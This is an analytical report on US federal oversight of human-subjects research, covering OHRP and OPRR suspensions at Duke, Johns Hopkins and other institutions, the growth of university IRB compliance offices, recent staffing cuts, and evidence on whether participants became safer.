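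Carome had run the compliance division when it was most active, so he was partly defending his own record. The surgeon's case also shows that OHRP could get a fault corrected without a formal investigation, which means the table overstates how much enforcement has declined. The Inspector General did not judge whether OHRP had responded properly to each allegation. But Carome is right about publicity. OHRP publishes a determination letter after a formal investigation and generally doesn't after an informal one, so other hospitals could not learn from the surgeon's case or be deterred by it.

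OHRP seldom evaluates an institution without a complaint. It completed 46 such evaluations from 2000 to 2015, or about three a year, and by 2017 it oversaw more than 13,000 institutions. If it had chosen at random, each institution would have had roughly a 1 in 4,500 chance of being evaluated in a given year. Large universities faced a higher chance because OHRP considers how much research an institution does.

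OHRP mostly relies on institutions to report their own failings. By the end of 2000, it had finished with 294 of their incident reports. The yearly figure had risen to 1,156 by 2014, then fell to 815 in 2015. OHRP told the Inspector General that its own guidance and training might explain the increase. It read every report but investigated only a few cases, including some that involved a death.

When OHRP does investigate, it nearly always finds a fault. Weil and colleagues examined determination letters to 146 institutions from August 2002 to August 2007, and 133 had at least one fault. Most of the institutions had been the subject of a complaint, so they were probably worse than average. But Borror said in Relias Media's *Common compliance problems* that she was "pretty sure that there are problems at every institution". If so, good compliance can make an institution's faults fewer and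 less serious, but it can't guarantee that an investigation will find none. Which institutions get into trouble then depends partly on who happens to complain, and that weakens the incentive to improve.

### Whether institutions believed the threat

It is hard to find out how often OHRP has suspended or restricted an assurance. Neither the Inspector General's yearly tables nor OHRP's published figures include these sanctions. The figures that Relias Media took from a review of OHRP's letters by Borror and colleagues (2003) cover faults, not sanctions. There were 1,120 faults in 269 letters to 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002.

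The partial counts suggest a few sanctions a year in the 1990s. The 17 restrictions GAO found from 1990 to mid-1995 come to about three a year, and the seven suspensions OPRR required between June 1998 and March 2000 come to about four. GAO's figure includes mild restrictions, so suspensions almost certainly became more common. Still, OPRR suspended research at fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 150 institutions it investigated in the later period.

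The earlier restrictions did not keep the system working well, since the Inspector General found in 1998 that IRBs were in jeopardy. They also attracted far less attention than the halt at Duke, which the Institute of Medicine said had sent "shock waves throughout the research community". In its view, the Duke case and those that followed made research administrators think about IRBs more intensely than they had in two decades.

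The HHS Office of Inspector General called this a "sentinel effect" in 2000 and collected some evidence for it. The Chronicle of Higher Education had described university administrators as "worried, even panicked". Attendance at the annual meeting of Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research, a professional association for research ethics, rose from about 900 in 1998 to 1,300 in 1999. The director of research affairs at Rush-Presbyterian, which OPRR had suspended in 1998, gave a talk there on the ten most common compliance problems. At another meeting, an ethicist from Duke asked what IRBs could learn from Duke's experience.

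This is good evidence that people noticed the suspensions, and it supports the claim that a few visible uses can make a threat believable. Duke's faults were ordinary, which may have helped. An administrator elsewhere could dismiss a death like Ellen Roche's as extremely bad luck, but she probably knew of a meeting at her own institution that had lacked a quorum. The evidence that institutions changed what they did is weaker. The Inspector General thought it "quite likely" that some institutions OPRR had never visited were giving their IRBs more support, but admitted that nobody could tell precisely how far the research community had responded.

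The faults in OHRP's letters offer a more indirect test. If the suspensions frightened other institutions, the faults that OPRR and OHRP had punished at Duke and Hopkins should have become rarer. Poor yearly reviews did, falling from 45% of institutions in Borror and colleagues' study to 22% in Weil and colleagues' study of the years that followed. But the share of institutions where researchers had changed a study without the IRB's approval rose from 25% to 35%. An institution that feared a suspension could fix its board's yearly reviews by hiring staff and adding meetings, but would have had much more trouble controlling hundreds of researchers.

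That reading is plausible but far from proven. Neither set of institutions was a random sample, and many of the later investigations covered a single complaint, so OHRP had fewer chances to notice poor yearly reviews elsewhere. Better training could also have produced the improvement without any fear of sanctions.

Any belief the suspensions created has had reasons to fade. In 2013 OHRP faced a public dispute over its finding that the consent form for SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen treatment in premature infants, did not properly explain the risks. The NIH had encouraged OHRP to reverse the finding, and the NIH director co-wrote an article against it in the New England Journal of Medicine. OHRP kept the finding but put on hold the corrections it had asked for.

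The HHS Office of Inspector General found that OHRP generally stood by its conclusions, having reversed only one finding in 492 evaluations since 2000. But OHRP had softened its remedies in all three cases that parts of the research community challenged, and the Inspector General thought the public argument might have made it more cautious. On one later occasion, OHRP asked its superiors in HHS for permission before requesting study documents from the NIH, and by April 2017 it still did not have them. A university lawyer could reasonably have doubted that OHRP would shut down a major research centre.

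OHRP also lacked the staff to do so often. In 2017 its compliance division had four people, one of them a temporary fellow, down from as many as eight. The office's whole budget had averaged about $6.9 million a year since 2000 and had changed little, so inflation had steadily reduced what the office could do.

The New York State Psychiatric Institute case showed that OHRP would still order a halt. It also took "probably 60-70%" of the compliance division's time, Lisa Buchanan estimated in the article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. The division did not have enough staff to handle two such cases at once. An administrator elsewhere could therefore conclude that OHRP would still impose the sanction, but was unlikely to impose it on her own institution while it was busy with the New York case.

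*Undermining Federal Oversight of Research Ethics* (Steinbrook, 2025) reports that in the spring of 2025 the Trump administration cut OHRP further, to about ten people, and disbanded the committee that had advised HHS on protecting research participants since 2003. Steinbrook put full staffing at about 40, but the office had been well short of that for years, with 22 staff in 2017. The cut was therefore severe, but smaller than a fall from 40 to ten.

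HHS also dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, effective 18 July. She had been trying to address the shortage of inspections. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reports that the NIH had agreed verbally to pay for audits of the research it funds, without waiting for complaints. The plan stopped after the NIH official who made the agreement retired. An HHS spokeswoman quoted by PureSource News said that OHRP "remains fully engaged and capable".

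The caseload makes that hard to believe. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* lists 17 active cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2019 and 3 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025). The number fell gradually to 10 by late 2024, then dropped to 2 within six months, during the same period as the staff cuts. Some of that drop reflects finished work, since only open cases count as active and OHRP closed the psychiatric institute's case during that time. But none of the three cases active in late 2025 was an evaluation without a complaint.

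The office was still receiving possible cases. Complaints about research on people rose from 63 in fiscal 2024 to 128 in fiscal 2025, and another 47 arrived in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Institutions sent 967 incident reports in fiscal 2025, slightly more than in fiscal 2019. Most institutions were still reporting their own faults, but the office had little capacity to pursue them.

### An illustration: what a rare halt costs on average

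The length of a halt matters a great deal to the theory. Suppose a hypothetical university receives $277 million a year for research on people, as Johns Hopkins did before its suspension. A 3-day halt would interrupt about $2.3 million of that research, and a 567-day halt, like the one in New York, would interrupt about $430 million.

The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If the university has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a halt in any year, the expected loss is $2,300 a year for the short halt and $430,000 a year for the long one. If a compliance office that removed the risk entirely cost $500,000 a year, a manager who considered only money would not pay for it to avoid either halt.

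The probability is the weakest part of the calculation. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is probably too high for the average institution with an assurance, but it may have been much too low for a large medical centre in 1999. If OPRR was watching about 200 such centres, seven suspensions in 22 months would mean a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 50 for each.

| | 3-day halt | 567-day halt |
|---|---|---|
| Research interrupted | $2.3 million | $430 million |
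| Expected yearly loss at 1 in 1,000 | $2,300 | $430,000 |
| Expected yearly loss at 1 in 50 | $46,000 | $8.6 million |
| Yearly chance at which a $500,000 office pays for itself | About 1 in 5 | About 1 in 860 |

If the chance of a halt is 1 in 50, the office is well worth its cost when halts are long but not when they last three days. If the office only halved the risk, the chances in the last row would have to be twice as high to justify its cost.

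These figures for interrupted funding could overstate the direct loss, because a university may be able to spend much of a grant later. They also leave out trials paid for by drug companies and the salaries of people who cannot work during a halt.

Damage to reputation could matter more than any of this, as Hopkins found even though its assurance was restored within three days. If a halt of any length cost a university $50 million in lost donations, recruits and volunteers, the expected loss from a 3-day halt would rise to about $1 million a year at an annual chance of 1 in 50, which is enough to justify the office. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be only about $52,000 a year.

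Uncertainty about how long a halt would last also strengthens the threat. If halts of 3 days and 567 days were equally likely, the average halt would interrupt about $216 million of research, nearly all of it due to the longer one. The New York case therefore made every later threat of suspension more serious, as long as institutions still thought OHRP might act.

A rare sanction may deter administrators more than the university's expected loss, a thousandth of $430 million a year, would suggest. A dean faces a small chance of losing her job, as the dean in Tulsa did, and may want a compliance office even if the university's accountants see no case for one. People also tend to overestimate a danger they have just seen in the news and to neglect it once the news stops. That would help explain the panic of 1999, and it suggests that one visible suspension does not deter for long.

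The calculation assumes that a compliance office lowers the chance of a halt. After the New York case, managers may fear that a new office would raise that chance for the first year or two, by finding serious faults before it can fix them. They could still want an office for other reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, keeping individual grants and protecting the people in their studies.

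## Surveys, budgets and interviews on how internal compliance offices changed

Large American universities and hospitals built much bigger internal compliance offices after the suspensions began, and officials at several cited the suspensions as a reason. The offices gained staff, money and knowledge of the rules. There is much less evidence that they gained the power to stop a study or became more independent of the researchers they oversaw. It is also uncertain how much of the growth the suspensions caused, because workloads were rising and the federal government made other demands in the same few years.

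### From one clerk to a professional office

The most detailed account comes from the sociologist Sarah Babb, in *Regulating Human Research* (2020). When Babb joined Boston College's IRB in 2009, she noticed that she and her faculty colleagues relied on the paid staff to tell them what the regulations required. She later interviewed more than 50 people, mostly current or former IRB administrators. The rest were former regulators, consultants and faculty board members.

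Until roughly the late 1990s, a faculty member usually ran the board, often unpaid, with one clerk to handle the paperwork. Members took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. Babb calls this the era of "approximate compliance".

The suspensions ended the earlier approach to compliance. According to Babb, federal officials were punishing institutions for breaking the rules without fully defining what compliance required. Institutions responded by adopting the most conservative reading of each rule, even for studies that were exempt or had no federal funding, and by hiring skilled people to interpret the rules. She calls this "hypercompliance". Reviews then became so slow that they obstructed medical research. From about the mid-2000s, offices used software, standard routines and outside contractors to speed them up, in what Babb calls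 the era of "compliance with efficiency".

So uncertainty as well as fear drove the hiring. If OPRR had told universities exactly how to run their boards, the universities might have needed clerks to follow the instructions rather than experts to guess what an inspector would want. Babb observes that compliance staff are fewer and less skilled in countries whose agencies give clearer signals.

The new staff also took over decisions. When Babb applied to conduct her interviews, staff in the IRB office, rather than a faculty member, decided that the interviews were exempt from full review. Staff had also written the templates for her consent form. With a riskier study, staff tell the researcher what to change before the faculty members discuss it. Some experienced staff sit on the board, where they can vote on risky studies and approve low-risk ones on their own.

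Babb found that offices grew most at institutions with the most federal money for biomedical research, and much less at liberal arts colleges, which had little sponsored research to lose. Most of her interviewees worked in the profession whose growth she described, so they were well placed to know how the work had changed, but they also had reason to think that institutions needed them.

### Staff and spending

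Surveys support Babb's account of the growth in staff. The best baseline is James Bell and Associates' 1998 study for OPRR. Wagner, Bhandari and colleagues (2002), in *Technical Appendix for The cost of operating institutional review boards (IRBs)*, used it to model a typical institution with a large volume of research, where five office staff handled 2,780 items a year, including nearly 800 new studies. The director and two administrators in the model were based on the Bell study. Wagner and colleagues added a database manager and a clerical assistant because experts thought the workload required them. In the Bell study, about 15% of the busy institutions had no administrators below the director. Boards at the busy institutions spent an average of three minutes on each new study, compared with 21 minutes at institutions with little research.

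In 2002 the bioethicist Jeremy Sugarman and his colleagues surveyed 63 academic medical centers. Those with more than 700 new studies a year averaged 14 IRB staff, and even those with fewer than 350 averaged six, according to *IRB costs are greater than previous estimates* (2005). The comparison with the Bell study is rough, because the two studies covered different institutions and may have counted part-time staff differently. But only a large difference in counting could explain the whole gap between five staff in the model and 14 in the survey.

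Total costs are a poorer guide to growth. Wagner and colleagues estimated an annual cost of $770,674 for the busy institution in their model, close to the median of $741,920 in the 2002 survey. But the first figure describes only institutions with a lot of research, and about half of it is the estimated value of the time that faculty chairs and members gave. By 2002 the work had moved from professors to employees, as Babb describes. The median for staff salaries that year was $463,107, about twice the $219,349 for board members' time, much of which was unpaid.

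Babb cites a slightly higher median of $781,224 for academic medical centers, from *Determining the Costs of Institutional Review Boards* (Speckman and colleagues, 2007). Speckman's team visited some of the institutions they had surveyed and found no statistically significant difference in total costs between the survey and the visits. Speckman had also worked on Sugarman's survey, so the two medians may come from overlapping data, and the gap between them isn't reliable evidence that costs grew between 2002 and 2007.

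Babb also cites a 2007 survey by Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research, the professional association whose meetings had filled up after the Duke halt. More than half of the respondents worked in offices with three or more full-time staff, and some offices had nine or more. Offices with only a part-time clerk were probably less likely to respond, so the true share may have been lower.

Offices that had grown could still be understaffed. Wagner and colleagues calculated that if no administrator handled more than 350 items a year, the busy institution in their model would have needed about eight administrators instead of two, and its yearly cost would have risen to $1.23 million. Staff were still complaining after the years of fastest growth. Of 80 comments in IRB Advisor's *IRBs say there's too much work, not enough help* (2005), 45 were about the number of staff, the type of staff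 or the money to pay for them.

Some of the growth didn't last. Relias Media's *2009 Salary Survey Results* showed a "striking decline" in staffing during the economic crisis. A recent review, *Human Research Protections during Emergencies*, found that many boards have too little money and too few staff even in normal times. An institution can cut its compliance staff for years without visible consequences, and some evidently did so despite the events of 1999.

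### Duke and Johns Hopkins before and after

Duke has the clearest before-and-after figures. Its IRB budget rose from $200,000 to more than $1.5 million, and it added four boards, The Duke Chronicle reported in October 2003. Ross McKinney, the medical school's vice-dean of research, attributed both changes to the halt. He also thought the federal criticism was probably right, because "we weren't giving adequate attention to any one study."

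Growth in research can't explain most of the budget increase. The 1999 halt disrupted about 2,000 studies, and by 2002 Duke was overseeing a little over 2,400. If those counts are comparable, the number of studies rose by about a fifth while the budget rose more than sevenfold, so the budget per study went from about $100 to more than $600. The old budget was presumably too small for years, but Duke did not raise it to this level until after OPRR stopped its research.

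OPRR had ordered Duke to add only one board. Duke may have added the other three because it feared a second halt, but it gave different reasons for planning a sixth. In 2002 it won a $250,000 NIH grant to improve its review system, and it said it needed the sixth board because clinical trials were multiplying and a new federal rule on medical privacy would soon bring more work.

The School of Medicine at Johns Hopkins had two review boards when OHRP inspected it in July 2001. By August 2002 it had four, besides the one at Bayview. OHRP also listed a new vice dean for clinical investigation, a regulatory affairs group and a group supporting the boards' computer and record systems, though it gave no staff numbers or budget. In 2003 the whole university had eight boards for about 3,500 studies and was about to add a ninth, according to its application for NIH money.

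Some of this growth began before the suspension. California Healthline reported at the time of the halt that Hopkins had already created a third board to cope with the rising volume of research. The university had also been making changes in response to OHRP's critical letter of October 2000. But Hopkins expanded far more in the 13 months after it lost its assurance.

At least one of the new posts still exists more than 20 years after OHRP lifted the restriction. Johns Hopkins Medicine lists the vice dean for clinical investigation as the official with authority over its programme for protecting participants.

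### Universities that escaped a suspension

Other institutions responded to the Duke halt in ways that ranged from reviewing their files to doubling their number of review boards. Glen Gaulton, a vice dean for research at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Duke Chronicle in June 1999 that the news had "forced everyone to take a look at the way we are doing things", but he was confident that Penn protected its patients properly. Three months later, Jesse Gelsinger died in a Penn experiment whose problems the university had not fixed.

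Stanford reviewed its record-keeping. Its research compliance director, Kathy McClelland, suggested that attention to clinical trials was growing anyway because more of them were succeeding.

Emory University hired an outside consultant and doubled its review committees from two to four, each meeting monthly (Rangus, 2001, *Human-subject research is well-scrutinized*). David Blake, an associate director of Emory's health sciences center, said the university had taken "a hard look" at its processes because of Duke. But Emory changed nothing after Ellen Roche's death and the halt at Hopkins. Blake thought such a death could not happen at Emory because the university applied for FDA approval when it tested investigational drugs.

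Emory's two reactions fit the idea that Duke's ordinary faults worried other institutions more than the death at Hopkins did. But a simpler explanation is that Emory had expanded only two years earlier and saw no need to again.

In May 2002 the University of Pittsburgh announced that it would go from four review committees to six, with more staff and rented office space. Levine and Maher (2002), in *Protection of Human Research Subjects and the IRB*, told researchers that the university was responding to its own growing workload and to new requirements that federal regulators had issued after "highly publicized failures" at other institutions. The office expected 27% more submissions in 2002 than in 2000, and over 50% more that needed full-committee review.

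| Institution | Suspended? | Boards before | Boards after | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke medical center | Yes, 1999 | 1 | 5 by 2002 | The halt; for a planned sixth board, workload and the privacy rule |
| Johns Hopkins School of Medicine | Yes, 2001 | 2 | 4 by August 2002, plus one at Bayview | OHRP's demands; for an earlier new board, workload |
| Emory | No | 2 | 4 after 1999 | The halt at Duke |
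| Pittsburgh | No | 4 | 6, announced in 2002 | Workload and federal scrutiny |

Emory doubled its committees without being suspended, and the Hopkins medical school doubled its boards after a suspension. This could mean that the threat of suspension worked well on institutions that were never suspended, or that every large research university needed more boards by then and would have added them eventually.

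### Expertise

Compliance staff became more professional as well as more numerous. Babb found that a growing share of IRB staff had advanced degrees and saw themselves as members of a profession. According to *2003 Salary Survey Results*, some job advertisements required a new certificate for IRB professionals by 2003, and at least two institutions gave a raise to staff who passed the test. In IRB Advisor's *2007 Salary Survey Results*, more than half of the 75 respondents earned over $60,000 a year. One director said that institutions which valued their programmes "throw money at" good staff to keep them.

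There is fairly good evidence that offices became more expert in the regulations. In 2001, OHRP was concerned that board chairs and members at Hopkins did not know the rules in detail, but a year later it found "enhanced knowledge" there.

However, protecting participants takes more than expertise in the rules. A regulatory specialist might well have told the Bayview board that inhaled hexamethonium required an application to the FDA, but would have been less likely to know of the old reports linking the drug to lung damage. Finding those called for a pharmacologist or a careful librarian.

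### Authority to stop a study

An IRB could already suspend a study before 1999, so the main question is whether boards and their staff became more willing to do so after the federal suspensions.

Staff gained considerable everyday influence. An administrator who screens applications can hold one back until the researcher has fixed the consent form. Pittsburgh's committees returned about 35% of new full-review studies for another round because the information was incomplete or inadequate, whereas the boards at Hopkins had approved studies with parts of the protocol missing. But Pittsburgh's leaders treated the 35% mainly as a source of delay and extra work. They set a goal of 10% or less, which they hoped to reach by educating researchers.

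Hopkins's boards were slow to assert themselves even after the halt. In October 2001 OHRP complained that chairs at the School of Medicine dominated the discussion of many studies, and that they often assumed a study was well designed because the NIH or another body had reviewed it. One board reviewed the consent form for a hormone study at two meetings in late July and required no changes. The university revised the form only after OHRP pointed out basic omissions, such as missing tests and risks.

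Johns Hopkins Medicine later put its expectations of researchers in writing in *Investigator Non-Compliance with IRB Approved Human Subjects Research* (2003), which limits approval to the specific procedures, materials and forms in the application and requires the whole study team to obey the board's conditions. Togias's team had broken this rule when it altered the solution Roche inhaled.

A rule like this depends on someone checking that it is followed. In Sugarman's 2002 survey, IRB staff spent 12% of their time monitoring compliance. In an office of 14 people, that is less than two full-time posts for an institution starting more than 700 studies a year. The cost surveys measured how staff spent their time, not how often they or their boards stopped a study. A count of stopped studies before and after 1999 would be much better evidence of the offices' authority than their budgets.

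### Independence from the researchers

Duke Health reported that before the halt at Duke, the medical center's Office of Grants and Contracts administered the IRB. The people who ran the review system worked for an office whose main business was research funding. The professional offices Babb describes, which have their own chain of command, are an improvement because an administrator who answers to a vice dean is less exposed to pressure from a single professor than a clerk who works for a faculty chair.

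She still works for the institution, though, and its interests can differ from participants' interests. IRB administrators told Babb that they felt bound to help their employers avoid bad publicity, according to *Outsourcing Ethics*, historian Zachary Schrag's review of her book for the AAUP. That motive might lead an office either to stop a dangerous trial or to keep quiet about it.

The boards were still full of researchers. Duke chose the acting chief of its division of ear, nose and throat surgery to head its second IRB. Pittsburgh was struggling to find members, so it decided that any faculty or staff investigator on a study needing full review would go into a pool for three years' service on a committee. This spread the work and brought in scientific knowledge, but it also meant that colleagues were judging each other's studies when they would soon need approval themselves.

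Employees who reported problems could still suffer for it. Cherlynn Mathias, who coordinated the melanoma trial in Tulsa, reported its faults to her university and eventually to OHRP. Senator Edward Kennedy said at a hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Human Subjects in Research* (2002), that her colleagues then harassed her and forced her out of a job she loved. Although Mathias did not work in a compliance office, a compliance officer who depends on the same managers would have reason to worry about similar treatment.

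Three suspended institutions, Rochester, Colorado and Johns Hopkins, consulted the Western Institutional Review Board, a commercial board, according to Emanuel (2006) in *Research Ethics Boards*. Two decades later, the New York institute went further and moved its studies to outside boards while it rebuilt its own. Outside boards avoid the conflict of reviewing colleagues' work, but commercial boards are paid by the customers whose studies they review. In 2018 the largest commercial board charged $1,864 per study, plus $1,076 for each principal investigator. University boards can face the same conflict. Pittsburgh began charging companies $1,500 for each initial review to help pay for its board's expansion.

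### How much did the suspensions cause?

The best argument that the suspensions mattered is about timing. In 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General warned that review boards were overworked and described how the spread of commercial research and multi-site trials made their work harder. Universities had therefore lived with overloaded boards for years, but workload alone had not persuaded Duke, Emory, Hopkins and Pittsburgh to expand their compliance offices. All four did so between 1999 and 2002.

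But the suspensions were not the only new pressure in those years:

- The FDA was inspecting many more IRBs.
- Gelsinger's death had led to hearings in Congress.
- In 2000 the NIH began requiring training in the protection of participants for researchers on its grants.
- Hospitals had to prepare for the privacy rule, which took effect in April 2003.
- Federal money made expansion cheaper, since the NIH gave Duke and Hopkins $250,000 each for their review systems.

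The new tasks can account for only part of the hiring. In the 2002 survey, staff spent 11% of their time on training and 7% on the privacy rule. Even if all of that work was new, it would have filled about two and a half posts in an office of 14.

The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, founded in 2001, sends outside experts to judge an institution's whole system against a set of standards. In 2002 Senator Edward Kennedy was preparing a bill to make accreditation compulsory for every IRB, while Senator Judd Gregg wanted to keep it voluntary. Accreditation influenced the two best-known universities whose research had been suspended. Hopkins cited its plan to apply when it asked the NIH for money in 2003, and Duke expected to finish reorganizing its boards before the accreditors visited in spring 2004.

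The suspensions may have indirectly caused some of the changes that accreditation prompted, because they were one of the reasons people wanted accreditation. The Institute of Medicine discussed the shutdowns at length in its 2001 report on accreditation standards. If a halt at Duke led universities to support accreditation, and accreditation led a university in another state to hire staff, the halt helped cause that hiring.

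Babb found that offices grew most at the institutions with the most federal biomedical money. The threat of suspension could explain this, since those institutions had the most to lose, but so could their workload, since they also had the most studies to review. *The State of IRB Staff in America*, a survey of medical schools grouped by their NIH funding in 2008, has the same difficulty because staff numbers, staff qualifications and the number of studies reviewed all differed with the amount of funding.

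A better test would compare universities with similar numbers of studies but different shares of federal money. If universities hired staff because they feared a suspension, those that depended more on federal funds should have hired more staff per study. Researchers could also compare suspended universities with similar ones that were not suspended, year by year from the mid-1990s. The cost surveys don't allow either comparison, because each covers a single period. Interviews can show that administrators remember the suspensions as a turning point, but not what would have happened without them.

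Edward Dove, who reviewed Babb's book for the online law journal Jotwell, found her main argument convincing but pointed out that professional staff had also multiplied in Canada and probably Australia. Some of the American growth might therefore have happened anyway. However, his evidence for Canada was personal experience, and OHRP's reach extends to research institutions in many other countries, so Canada may not be a clean comparison.

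The suspensions probably caused a large part of the expansion at Duke and sped it up at Hopkins and Emory. Nationally, they look like one important cause among several. They still affected attitudes years later. When Duke planned to coordinate its medical boards with the separate campus board in 2003, some campus staff objected that the separation had protected them in 1999. Linda George, who chaired the campus board, said many people were asking, "What if it happens to the Medical Center again?"

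### Why an audited office may do more than a symbolic one

Research on equal-opportunity law gives a reason to distrust all these figures. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers created offices to deal with discrimination, and sociologists who studied these offices concluded that many were partly "window dressing". Employees can sue under that law, and courts tend to favor employers that show visible signs of good faith. A written policy and an equal-opportunity officer may therefore protect a company in court, whether or not the officer changes how managers hire.

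Babb argues that IRB offices are different because inspectors, not courts, usually judge them. Lawsuits over IRBs are rare. An inspector from OHRP or the FDA asks for records showing that, for every decision, the board had a quorum, considered each required point and followed its own procedures. A written policy doesn't provide those records, so someone has to do the work and document it thousands of times a year.

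She offers two further pieces of evidence. The old faculty committees were already a respectable symbol of ethical concern, so an institution that wanted only a symbol had no reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars more. IRB offices, like compliance offices in financial services, also adopted software and outside contractors to cut costs, while equal-opportunity offices did not. Organizations try to save money on a task when it is large and they can't avoid it.

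This is a good argument that the offices do real work, but records can also be mostly for show. Schrag complains that the online courses many universities require teach researchers little beyond not repeating the crimes of Nazi doctors, yet the university still gets a record that everyone took the course. Babb herself found that offices sometimes lost sight of their original purpose as they became more efficient.

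If institutions build their compliance offices to satisfy inspectors, the offices will be strongest in the areas inspectors check. For years OPRR and OHRP mostly examined minutes, votes and written procedures, which would help explain why yearly reviews seemed to improve while researchers' compliance did not.

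## Studies of whether participants became safer and what the suspensions cost

Nobody has shown whether the suspensions made research participants safer. Researchers have studied who sits on review boards, how long boards take and what they discuss, but rarely whether the boards reduce harm to participants. There is more evidence about costs, but most of it concerns ethics review in general, so it is hard to tell how much the suspensions added.

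### What researchers have measured

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) is the fullest official attempt to answer the question. GAO staff read research published between 2010 and mid-2021 and consulted 11 experts, seven interested organizations and 11 organizations that run IRBs. They found that OHRP and the FDA inspect IRBs for compliance with the rules, but that neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect participants. GAO also cited four reviews of the field, including Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review, as evidence that nobody had a validated measure of this protection.

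Officials had known about this gap since at least 1998, when the Inspector General urged the agencies to work out performance measures with IRBs. A presidential bioethics commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. HHS paid the Institute of Medicine to study the system in 2000, but the resulting reports contained no specific criteria for judging an IRB.

More recent work has mostly covered other subjects. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on boards' members and their expertise. In *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*, Nesom, Petrof and Moore asked 55 IRB directors 77 questions to find out what a typical board looks like. Neither kind of information is enough to show whether a board would approve a dangerous study.

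Some researchers have come closer to measuring participants' safety by watching boards at work. Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce the risk, and half of all reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Members may have considered these points without mentioning them, but the pattern suggests that boards focus on the consent form, which is the easiest document to edit.

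Another method is to send boards a bad study and see what they do. *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007), by the law professor David Hyman, describes an experiment in which researchers submitted three flawed medical protocols to 22 IRBs at major universities. The boards caught only the most glaring problems, and one of the researchers complained that some of the changes the boards suggested would have made the studies worse. That experiment dates from the early 1980s, so it can't show what the suspensions did. In 2009 GAO reported that it had asked three commercial boards to approve a test of a fictitious medical device, and that one had agreed. If somebody had repeated such tests every few years at the same universities, we would have a much better idea of whether review improved after 1999.

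### Why a safer institution would be hard to recognize

Deaths caused by research are rare, so even a large improvement in safety could go unnoticed. Suppose that research kills one participant in 100,000 each year, and that a university has 15,000 participants, as Johns Hopkins did in 2001. It would have an average of 1.5 deaths in ten years, or 0.75 if better oversight halved the risk. The chance of having no deaths in that decade would be about 22% without the improvement and 47% with it, so a decade without deaths would be only weak evidence that oversight had made participants safer.

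To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 30 universities of that size and ten years of data from both before and after the change. Far fewer institutions of that size have ever had all their research suspended.

They would also need to know how many people took part in research and how risky it was. According to GAO, OHRP doesn't systematically collect either for each IRB. OHRP's register does include the number of active studies, but some of the entries are wrong. For example, one organization with eight IRBs reported their combined total for each one.

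Anyone counting deaths would still have to decide what caused them. In the Tulsa melanoma trial, 41 of 92 patients died, mostly of melanoma. HHS and other agencies considered making researchers report adverse events to a central federal database. An adverse event is any medical harm that happens during a study, whether or not the study caused it. OHRP officials thought they could use the database to compare IRBs. The agencies dropped the idea from the 2017 rule after many commenters doubted that figures from such different studies would support any general conclusion.

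Incident reports can be misleading here, because they tend to rise when oversight improves. A hospital might have 20 serious breaches a year, of which its staff discover and report a quarter, or five. If it then hires auditors, and breaches fall to 12 but the auditors find three-quarters of them, the hospital will report nine. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that the hospital had become nearly twice as dangerous, when breaches had fallen by 40%. The New York institute's reports of 2022 and 2023 may partly reflect this effect.

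Inspection results also depend heavily on which agency does the inspecting. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, 4% of the FDA's inspections of IRBs led to its most serious classification, whereas 52% of OHRP's routine inspections found that the IRB had broken the rules. The two agencies inspected different boards and used different thresholds, so neither percentage measures how much danger participants were in.

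Regulators suspend institutions after unusually bad periods, and most of those institutions would probably have improved over the next few years even without intervention. A fair study would need to compare them with similar institutions that were not suspended. There are few recent cases to compare, since OHRP told GAO that it had not restricted any institution because of the noncompliance it found from 2010 to 2021.

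### Paperwork and danger in the enforcement letters

Critics often complain that OHRP punished poor paperwork rather than danger. *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters*, by Weil and other current and former OHRP staff, provides the best available count. It sorts the 762 faults in letters from August 2002 to August 2007.

| Fault | Number | Share | What was typically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent forms or process | 260 | 34% | Risks left out, procedures poorly described, language too complex |
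| First review of a study | 153 | 20% | In nearly two-thirds, the board had not properly applied the criteria for approval, such as keeping risks low |
| Written procedures | 113 | 15% | Missing or inadequate rules for the board's work |
| Changes without approval | 40 | 5% | Ineligible people enrolled, a study drug substituted |
| Yearly review | 37 | 5% | Inadequate review of continuing studies |
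| Records | 31 | 4% | Poorly kept files, inadequate minutes |
| No IRB review or no valid consent | | 5% | Some experimental treatments carried more than minimal risk |

Faults in written procedures and records, which make up 19% of the total, are clearly about paperwork. About 10% involved researchers who had bypassed the board or the participants, which is clearly more serious. Most of the rest are harder to classify. For example, nearly a quarter of the consent faults were failures to describe the risks adequately. That is a defect in a document, but Ellen Roche's consent form had the same defect, and she may have lost the chance to refuse because of it.

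The complaint about paperwork is therefore exaggerated, but partly true. In letters from October 1998 to June 2002, OHRP and its predecessor found an average of about one fault in written procedures at each institution they cited on that subject. In later letters, the average was nearly four. In June 2007, OHRP sent the University of California at Berkeley a 33-page letter after reviewing its policies and guidelines. The FDA's warning letters to IRBs focus more on paperwork than OHRP's letters do. *A study of warning letters issued to institutional review boards* found problems with written procedures in 50 letters and with documentation in 47, but with consent forms in only 19.

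None of these counts includes injuries, and a vague sentence in a manual counts the same as an experiment done without consent.

Hyman thinks inspectors concentrate on form because it is easier to verify than whether a board weighed the risks well. His example is Johns Hopkins, and he writes that "no time was spent" considering whether better minutes or fewer subcommittees would have saved Roche. He is right that the missing minutes had nothing to do with her death. But he leaves out the first seven items in OHRP's letter, which dealt with the asthma study itself, including the failure to find published reports of lung damage.

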